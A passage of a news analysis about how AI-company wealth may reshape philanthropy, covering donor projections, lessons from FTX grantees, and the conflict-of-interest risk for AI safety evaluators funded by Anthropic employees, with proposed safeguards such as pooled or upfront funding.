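Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, predicts that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. In May, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated at least $37 billion a year. Both figures are projections of what donors intend to give to all causes.

Charities have begun to act on forecasts like these. In July, Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more money for such work in future. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, found investors to help it supply far more of the mobile phones that recipients need. Its president, Nick Allardice, said he was cautiously optimistic. Kumar Garg, who runs Renaissance Philanthropy, warned that spending so much money well is hard.

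Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, argued instead last December that existing donors should give sooner. He reasoned that if a great deal of money was coming the following year, a dollar given before then would be worth more, because charities would have less to spend. He also told Transformer that gifts from AI company employees would be safer than FTX's, because nobody could reclaim money the employees had earned legitimately, even if the whole industry failed.

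Kaufman is right about reclaimed money, but many of FTX's grantees were hurt when grants they had counted on never arrived. Anthropic's grantees could lose expected grants in the same way if its share price fell, even without fraud. Cameron Meyer Shorb, whose charity funds research on the welfare of wild animals, told the Associated Press that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. That lesson is harder to apply when many separate donors own the same stock.

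Shorb has met a couple of Anthropic employees, but he thinks relationships with the advisers who help donors plan their gifts may matter more. According to Transformer, several of these advisers, including Coefficient, Longview and the Astralis Foundation, will probably benefit from the new money. Established safety funders would then keep much of their influence over which groups get grants, even as their own share of the money shrank. Berger said he did not expect Coefficient to be overwhelmingly dominant.

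The donors' beliefs have also become a political target. After Anthropic announced its fund, Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, circulated a 2010 blog post in which Dario Amodei compared how bad an adult's death is with how bad an infant's is. In February, Sam Anschell of Coefficient had advised charities to expect such attention and to invest early in "high-integrity conduct".

### Evaluators whose donors own the shares

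The most serious worry is about the people who check whether AI models are safe. Anthropic's February 2026 safety policy recommends that independent bodies review AI companies' safety claims, and requires those bodies to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who led the work on the policy, wrote on LessWrong that many Anthropic employees belong to the AI safety community and "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might act as reviewers.

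An evaluator's ownership of Anthropic shares is easy to check. But an evaluator that owns none and gets half its budget from people who do might comply with the rule and still risk losing a lot of money. For a single evaluator, the donors' goodwill probably matters more than the share price. Suppose an evaluator spends $20 million a year, $10 million of it from Anthropic staff, and publishes a report that cuts the company's share price by 5%. If the donors reduce their gifts in proportion, the evaluator loses $500,000. If a fifth of the donors are offended and stop giving, it loses $2 million.

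One user of the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that donors from the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Transformer wrote that it was reasonable to suspect that MIRI and PauseAI would get little of the money. But some of Anthropic's employees are very worried about AI, and a donor-advised fund would let them support a harsh critic of their employer without their managers finding out, so their gifts could be more varied than these predictions suggest.

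METR refuses money from the companies it evaluates and from their employees, which is the clearest safeguard so far. METR has enough other donors to do this, but a smaller evaluator with the same rule might have to close. The rule would also be difficult to enforce if the money passed through other organisations. For example, an employee could give shares to a donor-advised fund, the fund could support Longview, and Longview could make a grant to an evaluator. To follow the rule, the evaluator would have to ask Longview where the grant money came from.

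Pooling can keep an evaluator from knowing which employees paid for its grant, so it can't try to please them. But the people who run the pool do know, and they want the donors to give again next year. A pool for evaluators would need managers who don't have to worry about keeping donors, perhaps because the donors have no say in whether the managers keep their jobs.

Donors could also give evaluators several years' funding upfront in cash. The evaluators would never own the shares, and neither a falling share price nor an angry donor could reduce their funding until the money ran out. Anthropic's founders can't sell most of their stock until November 2027, so they have almost a year to set up such an arrangement.
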